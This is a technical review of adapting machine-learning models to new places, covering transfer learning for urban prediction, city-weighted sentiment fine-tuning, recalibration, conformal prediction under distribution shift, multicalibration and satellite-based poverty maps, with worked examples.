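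However, the older models did no better when they learned from the other cities. In 21 of 28 comparisons, they did slightly better when they learned from Staten Island alone. The table gives the R² for UrbanVerse and for FlexiReg, the strongest of the older models.

| Outcome | FlexiReg, other cities | FlexiReg, Staten Island | UrbanVerse, other cities | UrbanVerse, Staten Island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
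| Check-ins | 0.407 | 0.477 | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Population | 0.389 | 0.412 | 0.603 | 0.589 |
| Carbon emissions | 0.609 | 0.716 | 0.781 | 0.772 |
| Night-time light | 0.869 | 0.899 | 0.945 | 0.939 |

Training on the other cities improved UrbanVerse's scores by 0.006 to 0.014, about the size of the variation between runs. With Staten Island data alone, its lead over FlexiReg is much larger for population, at 0.177. The results therefore support the model's design far more than training on other cities. They also show that a model of this kind can be moved to a new area with almost no loss in performance, which is useful where there is too little data to train one.

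Tang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, borrow from another city when the model makes a prediction. They forecast delivery orders in Shanghai, Hangzhou, Chongqing and Yantai, each divided into about 30 regions. They trained the model on one city and applied it to another, where ten regions had no order history, as if the company had just started to deliver there. To forecast a region's orders, the method:

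1. Makes a first forecast with a network that passes information between regions with similar descriptions.
2. Searches a memory of past periods in the source city for the eight that best match the region's description, its recent orders (if any) and the time of day.
3. Averages what happened next in those eight cases, giving closer matches more weight.
4. Adds part of this average to the first forecast. The network learns how much to add.

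The retrieval cut the mean absolute error by 4.5%, from 3.904 to 3.730 orders, averaged over the 12 possible pairs of source and target cities. The error fell for every pair, by between 1% (Shanghai to Yantai) and 7% (Hangzhou to Shanghai). The 12 pairs reuse the same four cities, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent tests.

The first forecast reduces the error more than the retrieval does. MTGNN, the best of the older networks in the same comparison, had an average error of about 4.81, and the network that makes the first forecast lowered that by about 0.9 before any retrieval. That network describes each region with public map and population data, which are also available for new regions. With retrieval, a company could add new local records to the memory without retraining anything, though Tang and colleagues tested only a memory from the source city.

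### A sentiment model for each Californian city

Ma and colleagues, who made the claim about overfitting to urban centres, combine fine-tuning with data from similar places. They collected 131,268 tweets about the January 2025 wildfires and kept 28,267 from 29 Californian cities, 13 urban and 16 non-urban. Many tweets had no geotag, so they used a language model to infer the location from the text and, failing that, relied on account details. Two annotators labelled 2,000 tweets as negative, neutral or positive.

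The model has two inputs. A text encoder turns the tweet into a list of numbers. A second encoder does the same for mobility data, which summarise daily trips in the tweet's city from the GPS records of mobile phones. A small fusion network combines the two lists, and a classifier turns the result into a probability for each sentiment. Training has three stages:

1. Train everything except the text encoder on a large set of tweets labelled by a language model.
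2. Freeze both encoders and train the fusion network and classifier on hand-labelled tweets. The result is the global model.
3. For each city, train the fusion network and classifier further on the city's own tweets and on tweets from similar cities.

To find similar cities, another encoder turns each city's census figures and wildfire risk into a list of numbers. During training, the method picks a city A and three others: P has almost the same wildfire risk as A, S has a moderately different risk and N a very different one. The encoder learns to minimise

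−ln σ(λ[sim(A, P) − sim(A, S)] + (1 − λ)[sim(A, S) − sim(A, N)])

where sim is the cosine similarity between two cities' lists, λ is a weight between 0 and 1, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Suppose that λ is 0.5 and the similarities to P, S and N are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is then about 0.53. If the similarities were the other way round, it would be about 0.88, so training pushes them into the order of the cities' wildfire risk.

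The method then takes the K cities most similar to city i and gives each neighbour j the weight

αᵢⱼ = exp(γ sim(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(γ sim(i, k))

This formula, called a softmax, makes the weights add up to 1. With γ = 2 and three neighbours whose similarities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the weights are 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. Finally, the method adapts the model to city i by minimising

(1/Z) × [Σ loss on tweets from i + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ × (Σ loss on tweets from j)]

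where Z is a constant that rescales the total.

### What the adaptation changed

The table shows the published results with and without the third stage. Recall and F1 are averages over the three sentiments.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, text only | 0.7143 | 0.3333 | 0.2778 |
| City-specific, text only | 0.7237 | 0.4180 | 0.3967 |
| Global, text and mobility | 0.7547 | 0.5252 | 0.5549 |
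| City-specific, text and mobility | 0.7722 | 0.5652 | 0.5923 |

City-specific training improved all three scores with both kinds of input, and also in a third design that described the mobility data in words and added that description to the tweet. But F1 on negative tweets fell from 0.4790 to 0.4404 in the best model. RoBERTa, a standard text model, scored 0.4485 on these tweets, and the language model Mistral scored 0.5383.

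The published scores also reveal roughly what happened to individual tweets. This is an inference, but a fairly safe one. All nine accuracies in the paper's main comparisons equal a whole number of tweets divided by 742, to four decimal places. A test set of 1,484 would fit too, but it would leave few of the 2,000 hand-labelled tweets for training. With 742 tweets, the recall and F1 scores of the two models that use text and mobility match these counts exactly:

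| Sentiment | Test tweets | Found by global model | Found by city-specific models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 144 | 57 | 48 |
| Neutral | 530 | 485 | 496 |
| Positive | 68 | 18 | 29 |
| All | 742 | 560 | 573 |

On this reading, the adapted models correctly classified 11 more neutral tweets and 11 more positive ones, but nine fewer negative ones, a net gain of 13. The gain on positive tweets alone would have raised F1 by more than it actually rose, because F1 gives the 68 positive tweets together as much weight as the 530 neutral ones. The adapted models missed two-thirds of the negative tweets, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to show where people are in distress.

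A gain of 13 tweets could also be due to chance. The counts imply that for at least 31 tweets, either the global or the adapted model was right and the other was wrong. If there were 45 or more such tweets, the gain would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The text-only global model has an accuracy of 0.7143, exactly what a model would score by always answering "neutral", since 530 of the 742 tweets are neutral. This failure comes from class imbalance. If the model were biased towards cities, it would tell the classes apart in Los Angeles but not in Tulare.

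Ma and colleagues do not report separate accuracies for urban and non-urban cities, so the 13 extra tweets could all come from Los Angeles. Without those accuracies or a calibration measure, their claims of fairer and better calibrated predictions rest on two other kinds of evidence, both weak.

One set of maps shows sharper contrasts between cities with the adapted model. The maps use an index equal to the number of positive tweets minus the number of negative ones, divided by their sum. Los Angeles scores −1 with the adapted model, meaning it found no positive tweets there. The sharper contrasts could be errors, and the paper does not compare the index with hand labels for each city.

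The other is a correlation between sentiment and mobility. In Altadena, a community hit by one of the fires, mobility explained 61% of the variation in the adapted model's sentiment scores and 55% in the text-only model's. But the adapted model uses mobility as an input, so its output would tend to follow mobility even if people's feelings did not.

The experiments also don't show which part of the method works. The paper does not test fine-tuning on each city's own tweets, either alone or with tweets from random cities, so the gain may have nothing to do with the cities' similarity. Adding mobility data doubled the global model's F1, even though these data describe a whole city and can't distinguish an angry tweet from a grateful one posted there on the same day. The fusion network may have helped only by giving the model more parameters to train. Replacing the mobility data with random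 numbers, as Qu and colleagues did for river basins, would test this.

### How a large neighbour can still dominate

The method applies its weights to each tweet, not to each city. Suppose a town has 12 labelled tweets and five neighbours, each with a weight of 0.2. One neighbour is a large city with 300 labelled tweets, and the others have ten each.

| Source of tweets | Tweets | Weight per tweet | Total weight | Share |
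|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town itself | 12 | 1 | 12 | 15% |
| Large neighbour | 300 | 0.2 | 60 | 75% |
| Four small neighbours | 40 | 0.2 | 8 | 10% |

The large city has five times as much influence on the town's model as the town does. The softmax doesn't prevent this, because it limits the sum of the weights and not the number of tweets they multiply. The developer could correct this by dividing each neighbour's weight by its number of tweets, nⱼ. If every tweet from neighbour j had the weight 12αᵢⱼ/nⱼ, all five neighbours together would count as much as the town's own 12 tweets, and the large city would supply 10% of the total. The developer could replace the 12 with another number chosen by cross-validation.

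The published label shares suggest that borrowing had a large effect on some cities' training data. Tulare seems to have gone from 11 labelled tweets to 77, and Riverside from 12 to 116. Tulare's negative share fell from 54.55% to 25.97%. These inferred counts are unweighted. If each borrowed tweet had a weight of 0.2, the negative share in Tulare's training data would be about 36%.

Ma and colleagues present the more even mix of labels as an improvement in fairness. It could be one, since 11 tweets, six of them negative, are too few to measure opinion in Tulare reliably, and adding tweets from similar places may well correct for chance. But if people in Tulare really were more distressed than people elsewhere, the borrowed tweets would lead the model to underestimate their distress. How much the borrowed tweets change the model's estimates should depend on how similar the other places are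 to Tulare, not on how many tweets came from them.

### Similar in what respect?

The city encoder receives dozens of census variables, including income, rent and ethnicity, but it is trained only to order cities by wildfire risk. Because the risk score is also an input, the encoder could achieve a low loss by copying that score and ignoring everything else. Two cities with the same fire risk may differ in how their residents write, how many of them had to flee and what they think of the authorities. Any of these differences could change what a phrase implies about sentiment. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that choosing cities by wildfire exposure alone is a limitation and sometimes produces extreme similarity values.

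The similarities may also have little influence on the weights. Neighbours must have a similarity between 0 and 1, so with γ = 1 the most similar neighbour can have at most 2.7 times the weight of the least similar one. A larger γ would make the weights differ more, but that only helps if the similarities measure something relevant.

A developer could instead compare the text of the tweets, much as GeoSpOT compares images when choosing source countries. This would detect differences in vocabulary, but not phrases whose meaning varies between towns. A more direct method is to train a model on one city and measure how well it predicts the hand labels in another. With 40 labelled tweets per city, however, an accuracy of 75% has a 95% interval of about ±13 points, which is too wide to rank 28 possible neighbours. Grouping the cities in advance, for example by whether residents had to evacuate,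 would give each comparison more labels.

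## Recalibrating predictions for a new place

Recalibration keeps the model and changes only the probabilities it gives. It suits models like the maternal-risk model in Nigeria, which ranked women fairly well but gave badly wrong probabilities. A simple correction has only one or two parameters, so forty labelled tweets may be enough to improve a model's probabilities, even though they are too few to rank a city's possible neighbours. The choice of method depends on whether labelled cases, the overall frequency of the outcome, or only unlabelled inputs are available from the new place.

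### Corrections that use local labels

Let L be the log-odds of the model's original prediction. The three standard corrections are:

| Method | Corrected log-odds | Fault it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept correction | a + L | Predictions are all too high or all too low |
| Temperature scaling | L / T | Predictions are too extreme or too close to 50% |
| Logistic recalibration (Platt scaling) | a + bL | Both |

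The developer picks the values of a, b or T that make the local labels most likely. An intercept correction chosen this way makes the average prediction equal to the outcome rate in the local sample. Temperature scaling leaves a prediction of 50% at 50%, so it cannot fix a model that predicts that a rare outcome will be common.

With several classes, temperature scaling divides each class's score by T before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% when T is 1, and 51%, 31% and 19% when T is 2. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

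None of these corrections makes a model better at separating positive from negative cases within a place. As long as b and T are positive, the corrections keep the predictions in the same order, so the AUC does not change.

*A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that predicts which patients will stay long in hospital after aortic surgery. At a second hospital, the calibration slope was 0.86, not significantly different from 1, but the intercept was 1.63. Patients there stayed longer on average, perhaps because of different discharge policies. Correcting the intercept would raise a prediction of 20% to about 56%. The interval for the intercept was 0.91 to 2.36, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from 38% to 73%.

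By contrast, *Development and validation of a machine learning model for sperm DNA fragmentation* reports an intercept of only −0.20 but a slope of 2.20 among 290 men at a second centre. The model ranked the men very well, with an AUC of 0.945, but its predictions were too moderate. Logistic recalibration would change a prediction of 20% to about 4% and one of 80% to about 95%. Changing the intercept alone would move both predictions in the same direction, making one of them worse.

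### How many labels a correction needs

In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested temperature scaling on models that sort images of white blood cells into five types. They trained a final layer for each of 15 image encoders on one dataset, then applied the models to three others produced with different microscopes and preparation methods. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.004 on new images from the first dataset and about 0.35 on the others.

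| Temperature chosen with | Average ECE on the other datasets |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.351 |
| Labels from the original dataset | 0.308 |
| 4 local labels | 0.165 |
| 16 local labels | 0.100 |
| 64 local labels | 0.081 |
| All local labels | 0.074 |

A handful of labels removed most of the calibration error because nearly all of it was overconfidence, which a single temperature parameter can reduce. Fitting the temperature on the original dataset helped little because the models were already calibrated there, so the best value was close to 1. Recalibration did not improve accuracy. The F1 score had fallen by between 34% and 72% from one dataset to another, so the recalibrated models were still often wrong, but their confidence was closer to their accuracy.

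A temperature chosen on data from elsewhere can do harm. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes temperatures chosen on one collection of chest X-rays, CheXpert, and applied unchanged to another, MIMIC-CXR. The ECE did not improve consistently, and confidence in wrong answers rose, because the temperatures were below 1 and made predictions more extreme.

Lehmann and colleagues also found that temperature scaling could not counteract the overconfidence of image models under simulated cloud, noise and blur. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, which is meant to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. They tested these corrections only on simulated changes, not on new regions.

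Small errors take far more labels to correct than large ones. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) examines a model used at an urban hospital and two mostly rural ones in Tennessee to predict whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Under a published guideline on sample size, precise logistic recalibration would take about 16,500 patients at one rural hospital, which had 3,187 in an average year, and about 15,300 at the other, which had 905. The urban hospital needed about 14,200 and had 42,300.

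Pooling the three hospitals' data met the guideline but hardly helped the rural hospitals. The urban hospital supplied 88% to 97% of the patients, so the pooled correction was almost the same as the urban one. Corrections from each rural hospital's own data were closer to ideal on average but varied more from year to year.

Brown and colleagues also tried copying local records until there were enough, and report that this worked at the larger rural hospital. But copies contain no new information, and copying made almost no difference in their second experiment, which used intensive-care records from many US hospitals, grouped by size within each region. A model trained on the largest hospitals predicted deaths in the smaller ones. The table shows the distance from perfect calibration, √(a² + (b − 1)²), where a is the calibration intercept and b is the slope.

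| Group of smaller hospitals | Correction from the largest hospitals | Correction from all hospitals | Local correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast, first | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Northeast, second | 1.07 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Northeast, third | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| South, first | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| South, second | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| South, third | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Local correction was the best method in five of the six groups and by far the worst in the sixth. That group had 3,242 patients for recalibration, more than any of the northeastern groups, so a shortage of patients does not fully explain the poor result. It also needed the least correction. The local corrections were based on 2014 data and tested on 2015 data, and something may have changed in between.

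### Partial pooling

Partial pooling mixes a place's own correction with the average over other places, much as fine-tuning mixed a local slope with a global one. The local estimate gets more weight when it is precise. For the intercept,

combined intercept = w × local intercept + (1 − w) × average intercept, with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the local intercept and τ is the standard deviation of the true intercepts across places. The developer can estimate τ from the spread of the intercepts in places with many labels, after subtracting the part due to sampling error.

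Suppose the average intercept is −0.2 and τ is 0.5. A town has 50 labelled cases, about 20% of them positive, and a local intercept of −1. The standard error of the local intercept is about 1/√(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 0.35, so w is about 0.67 and the combined intercept is −0.73. With 500 cases, w would be 0.95 and the combined intercept would be −0.96. For towns with 50 cases, the expected squared error of the intercept is 0.125 with the local estimate, 0.25 with the average and 0.083 with the combination.

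The calculation assumes the town is like a random draw from the same population as the other places. If the other places are all large cities and the town differs from them systematically, their average pulls the town's estimate in the wrong direction. Using separate averages for urban and rural places reduces this risk, if there are enough rural places to estimate their average.

The slope often needs more pooling than the intercept, because it is harder to estimate from few cases and may vary less between places. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* describes a model tested by leaving out one hospital at a time. The slope varied between hospitals no more than chance would explain, while an estimated 83% of the variation in the intercept was beyond chance. Most of that intercept variation came from one hospital with few patients,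 and partial pooling would moderate its estimate. A developer could therefore start with a shared slope and partly pooled intercepts, and let the slope vary only if the data clearly require it.

### Corrections that use only the local outcome rate

Sometimes nobody has labelled individual cases, but the overall frequency of the outcome is known. For example, a hospital may publish the share of infections that resist an antibiotic. Under label shift, this one number is enough to recalibrate a model.

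By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive equal the overall odds of the outcome multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the case's inputs are among positive cases than among negative ones. Label shift changes the overall odds but not the likelihood ratio, so

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

where π_old is the outcome rate where the model is calibrated and π_new is the rate in the new place. Consider a model that is calibrated where 30% of cases are positive and used where 10% are. The overall odds fall from 3/7 to 1/9, so every prediction's odds are multiplied by 7/27, or about 0.26. A prediction of 50% has odds of 1, which become 0.26, a probability of 21%. A prediction of 90% becomes 70%.

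This corrects the intercept by ln(7/27), or −1.35, which is calculated from the two outcome rates instead of labelled cases. It leaves the ranking unchanged for the same reason.

A small sample gives a poor estimate of the outcome rate. For a true rate of 10%, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points with 50 labels and 1.5 points with 400. Estimates from 50 labels will typically fall between about 2% and 18%, so a corrected prediction that should be 21% could be anywhere from 4% to 34%. With 400 labels, the corrected prediction would typically be between 15% and 26%. An official figure based on thousands of cases can be much more precise if it is recent and uses the same definition of the outcome as the model.

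In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) tested the correction on models that predict antibiotic resistance. They trained the models on three of four US hospital systems at a time and applied them to the fourth, which gave 20 combinations of model and hospital system. The correction lowered the average ECE from 0.044 to 0.033 and improved 15 of the 20 combinations. In five of the 20, the local resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points. Across those five, the average ECE fell from 0.061 to 0.037, and four improved.

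These modest gains are somewhat optimistic, because Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues used the true resistance rate in the test data, which a hospital would not know in advance. They also report a much larger gain where the local rate was 40%, with median ECE falling from 0.20 to 0.06. However, they created that shift artificially, by resampling cases to change the rate while keeping the distribution of predictions the same within each outcome. This guaranteed that the correction's main assumption held.

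### How the label-shift correction can mislead

The correction can go badly wrong if the outcome rate changes for a reason other than label shift. Suppose half the cases in the source show a warning sign, and 50% of these and 10% of the others are positive. The model predicts these rates exactly. The overall rate is 30% in the source and 10% in the new place. The table compares label shift with a concept shift in which the sign no longer predicts the outcome.

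| Cases | Original prediction | Corrected prediction | True rate, label shift | True rate, concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sign | 50% | 21% | 21% | 10% |
| Without the sign | 10% | 3% | 3% | 10% |

Under concept shift, the corrected predictions are twice the true rate for cases with the sign and less than a third of the true rate for cases without it. The original predictions for cases without the sign were right, so the correction made them worse. If half the cases still show the sign, the average corrected prediction is about 12%, close enough to the true 10% that the correction appears to have worked.

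The correction can also introduce errors under covariate shift. If the rate is lower only because no case in the new place has the sign, the original predictions of 10% are already right, and the correction lowers them to 3%.

The developer can partly check for label shift using unlabelled inputs. If label shift lowered the outcome rate from 30% to 10%, the share of cases with the sign would fall from 50% to about 40%. A share that stays at 50%, as in the concept-shift example, or falls to zero is evidence against label shift. More generally, the developer can use the source data to calculate the distribution of predictions expected at the new outcome rate and compare it with the actual distribution. A match does not prove that the correction is right, because concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged.

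A related method estimates the outcome rate itself from unlabelled cases. If a model flags 80% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones, and it flags 26% of all cases in the new place, the rate must be (26 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 10%. But if the model flags 25% of negative cases there because the equipment is different, it will flag 30.5% of all cases, and the estimate will be 17.5% even though the true rate is still 10%.

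Sharma and Tapadiva tried this method on the blood images with 18 combinations of dataset and cell frequencies. Adjusting the predictions to the estimated frequencies lowered the F1 score in all 18, by 0.035 on average. They set the frequencies artificially, by resampling, but the differences in equipment were real. They did not report the effect on calibration.

### Corrections that use only unlabelled inputs

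Importance-weighted temperature scaling chooses a temperature using labelled source cases, but gives more weight to those that resemble the target. It minimises

Σᵢ w(xᵢ) × loss(yᵢ, prediction for xᵢ at temperature T)

where w(x) is the same density ratio as in weighted training. The labelled cases must be ones that the model did not see in training.

Suppose a model that chooses between two classes is always 90% confident, but is right for 90% of city images and 70% of village images. Villages make up 10% of the source and 80% of the target, so village images get a weight of 8 and city images a weight of about 0.22. Without weights, the best temperature is 1.1, which lowers the model's confidence to 88%, its average accuracy in the source. With weights, the best temperature is 2.1, which lowers the confidence to 74%, the average accuracy in the target. Because a single temperature gives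 both groups the same confidence, the model would still be underconfident about cities and slightly overconfident about villages.

Like weighted training, this calculation assumes covariate shift and a source that contains every kind of input in the target. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) sets out both assumptions for such weights. If the model is right for only 50% of village images in the new country, the calculation will still give 74%.

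With labels from many places, a developer can instead learn to predict the temperature a new place will need:

1. Find the best temperature in each source place, using cases left out of training.
2. Describe each place by figures that need no labels, such as the model's average confidence and the average of each image feature.
3. Fit a simple model that predicts the temperature from these figures.
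4. Apply it to the unlabelled data from the new place.

This allows the relation between inputs and outcomes to differ between places, as long as the figures in step 2 predict the temperature in the new place as they did in the others. The sample size for step 3 is the number of places, so a million images from eight cities provide only eight temperatures. Leaving out one place at a time shows whether the predicted temperatures are any better than the average temperature.

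Another approach adjusts the features before the model makes its prediction. Sharma and Tapadiva rescaled the image features in each new dataset using averages that gave every predicted cell type equal weight. This lowered the ECE from 0.348 to 0.290, and also applying the temperature from the original dataset lowered it to 0.254. With four local labels, the ECE was 0.165. Where possible, labelling even a few local cases is likely to be a better use of time than a more elaborate correction without labels.

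### Prediction sets and intervals for a new place

Conformal prediction can produce intervals for numbers as well as the sets of classes described earlier. Coverage is the rate at which these intervals or sets contain the true value. To get intervals with 90% coverage, a developer takes n labelled cases left out of training and sorts the sizes of the model's errors on them from smallest to largest. The interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus the error in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, that is the 90th smallest error. The method guarantees 90% coverage however poor the model is, but only if the new case is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning roughly that it could just as well have been one of them.

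That assumption does not hold in a new city. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), prediction sets for CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue images, reached their stated coverage on familiar data but not under domain shift. The paper recommends a new calibration sample for each domain.

Weighted conformal prediction replaces the simple count with density ratios. When predicting for input x, the error on labelled case i gets the weight

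w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)]

The remaining weight, which belongs to the new case, goes to an infinite error. The half-width of the interval is the smallest error for which errors up to that size make up at least 90% of the total weight.

In the earlier example, 100 labelled source cases would include ten villages with a weight of 8 each and 90 city cases with a total weight of 20. For a new village, the interval must be at least as wide as the largest of the ten village errors. If only five of the 100 cases were villages, each would need a weight of 16. The new village would then have 16/116 of the total weight, or 14%, so no finite interval could reach 90% coverage. An infinite interval is useless for a decision, but it is a correct sign that the source has too few similar cases.

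Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026) point out in *Multi-source conformal prediction* that the guarantee is exact only under covariate shift and with the true density ratios. In practice, the developer has to estimate the ratios. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) gives a bound on the coverage lost through errors in these estimates. If the weights suit a place where 60% of cases are villages and the true share is 80%, guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 70%, though actual coverage may be much higher.

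*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that weights can also correct for label shift, in which case they depend on the outcome instead of the inputs.

The stated coverage is also an average over possible calibration samples. Even without any shift, the coverage from a single sample of 50 cases typically differs from 90% by about 4 points. Pournaderi (2026) examines this variation for the weighted method in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*.

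Hore and colleagues tested a related method on satellite images from FMoW. The method makes separate prediction sets for five world regions and, for each new image, uses the set from the region with the most similar images. Overall coverage was 88.6%, against a target of 90%, and a typical set contained about seven of the 62 land-use classes. Coverage was near or above the target in Africa, the Americas and Oceania, and lower in Asia and Europe, so data-poor regions did not do worst. However, all five regions supplied calibration data, so the study did not test the method on a new region.

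Sen and Saha (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*, predicted average air pollution at 723 monitoring sites in the United States, using three methods that account for the similarity of nearby sites. With a target of 90%, coverage was between 88.7% and 89.8% when they left out random sites, and between 87.3% and 87.9% when they left out one state at a time. The average drop was small, but coverage differed greatly between states.

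### Calibration in many groups at once

A single correction for a whole place can leave errors in opposite directions within it. Multicalibration asks for calibration in every one of a chosen list of groups, which may overlap, such as rural cases, older people and rural older people. For each group g and each predicted probability p, it requires

average of (outcome − p) among cases in g with prediction p ≈ 0

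A simple algorithm searches the existing predictions for a group and a prediction level where the average error exceeds a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. It shifts those predictions by the average error and repeats the search until no such group remains. The process must end because each shift lowers the average squared error, which cannot fall below zero. For example, shifting 5% of the cases by 10 percentage points lowers it by 0.05 × 0.1², or 0.0005.

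Because the shifts differ between groups, multicalibration can change the ranking of cases within a place, unlike the corrections above. It can also help in a new place without labels, if that place is a different mixture of the same groups. A model calibrated for both villages and cities stays calibrated when the share of villages rises from 10% to 80%. This assumes that the villages and cities in the new place are like those in the source.

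Calibrating predictions for many groups also requires many labels. In a sample of 2,000 cases, a group that makes up 10% of the sample has only about 20 cases at each of ten prediction levels. The standard error of an observed frequency near 50% is then about 11 percentage points. Unless the tolerance allows for this error, the algorithm will mostly adjust predictions in response to noise.

Conformal prediction has the same difficulty when a developer calibrates groups separately. *Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (2026) warns that a single threshold for everyone can hide poor coverage in some groups, but that a separate threshold for a small group may be infinite. For 90% coverage, the threshold is infinite for any group with fewer than nine labelled cases.

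*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested group calibration on 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 US hospitals. The study predicted deaths and used different hospitals for training, calibration and testing. One version calibrated predictions separately for patients with and without a certain measurement in their records. The table gives the largest difference, in percentage points, between any group's coverage and the 90% target after pooling the test hospitals.

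| Model | One threshold | Groups by recorded measurement | Three groups by predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Boosted trees | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

When You and colleagues evaluated each hospital separately, the benefit of grouping by measurement shrank for all three models, and grouping made the boosted trees' results worse. Pooling the hospitals had let errors cancel. For example, 95% coverage at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size average to 90%.

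### When to withhold predictions

Withholding only the least confident predictions fails if a model is overconfident in the new place, as it did on the degraded images that Lehmann and colleagues tested. A small sample of local labels gives a better warning. Sen and Saha split the monitoring sites in each omitted state in half. They used the first half to measure how large the errors were relative to what the intervals assumed, and predicted the coverage from this ratio. For example, if errors are 1.38 times as large as assumed, intervals meant to cover 90% of cases should cover about 77%. They then checked their predictions on the second half.

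| States, by relative size of errors | Predicted coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with the smallest errors | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| Six in the middle | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Six with the largest errors | 76.9% | 74.4% |

The check clearly identified the states where the intervals were too narrow, but it could cover only 19 of the 49 regions because the others had fewer than 16 monitoring sites. So the places with the least data are also the hardest to check. A developer without labels in such a place should be more willing to withhold predictions, particularly for inputs unlike any in the training data.

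Whether to withhold a prediction also depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a clinic treats anyone whose risk is above 20%, and uses the label-shift correction with an outcome rate estimated from 50 labels. An original prediction of 50% could correspond to a risk between 4% and 34%, so the clinic should not base treatment on it, but can order a further test. An original prediction of 90% corresponds to a risk between 26% and 82%. That whole range is above the threshold, so the clinic can treat the patient if label shift is a reasonable assumption.

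If the calibration slope is close to zero in a reasonably large local sample, the model is of little use there. The clinic should withhold all of its individual predictions and use the local outcome rate until it has a better model. If the model ranks patients well but its probabilities are uncertain, the clinic can still use it to decide whom to examine first, without showing anyone a percentage.

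## Poverty maps from satellite images as a worked case

Governments and aid agencies face a choice like the clinic's when they use a poverty map to decide which places receive money. Household surveys reach only some places, so the map fills the gaps with a model that predicts wealth from satellite images, which cover the whole country.

### Making and using a poverty map

The usual procedure has four steps:

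1. Survey households in a sample of neighbourhoods and villages, and average their wealth in each place.
2. Turn the satellite images of each place into features.
3. Train a model to predict wealth from the features.
4. Apply the model to images of the places that the survey missed.

An aid programme can use a poverty map to rank places by predicted wealth and pay people in the poorest. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, list programmes in Togo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi that used such maps to target social assistance. The programme in Malawi paid cash in urban areas during the COVID-19 pandemic, so its map had to distinguish poor neighbourhoods from richer ones within cities. Researchers have also used such maps to measure the effects of development programmes in Uganda and Rwanda.

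Aiken and colleagues tested maps of ten countries. For seven of them, they took wealth data from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which score households by their possessions. They built a similar index for Mexico, and used estimated consumption for India and household income for the United States. The number of regions per country ranged from 1,128 in Honduras to 63,356 in India, and the survey classed each one as urban or rural.

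The features came from MOSAIKS, a public tool that passes satellite images through a network with fixed random filters and produces 4,000 numbers for each region. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, then predicted wealth from these numbers. Aiken and colleagues trained a separate model for each country on a random 75% of its regions and tested it on the other 25%. They repeated this for 100 random splits.

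These models are national, and random splits do not test how well they work in a country without a survey. The earlier PovertyMap results are closer to the global case because they come from pooled models tested in new countries.

### Accuracy within cities and within the countryside

Over whole countries, the average rank correlation between predicted and true wealth ranged from 0.71 to 0.83. It ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas and from 0.40 to 0.82 within rural areas. In every country, at least one of the urban and rural correlations was more than 0.09 below the national one.

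The table also shows how well a second model ranked wealth. Aiken and colleagues trained this model only to predict from the images whether a region was urban.

| Country | Rural share of regions | Easier to predict | Rank correlation, wealth model | Rank correlation, urban model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 30% | Urban | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Honduras | 56% | Rural | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| India | 94% | Rural | 0.74 | 0.26 |
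| Indonesia | 58% | Rural | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Kenya | 61% | Rural | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Mexico | 56% | Rural | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Nigeria | 59% | Rural | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Peru | 39% | Urban | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Philippines | 64% | Rural | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| United States | 42% | Urban | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Rural areas were easier to predict in seven of the ten countries, so these models do not generally favour cities. In all ten, however, the group with more regions in the data was easier to predict. Urban areas were easier only in the three countries with mostly urban regions, and three countries picked at random from the ten would match those three only once in 120 times. This fits the idea that models predict best in data-rich places, whether or not those places are cities. But the larger group may also differ in other ways, such as how widely its wealth varies. Separating these explanations would require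 changing the mix of training regions within a country, as Johnson and colleagues did with tweets.

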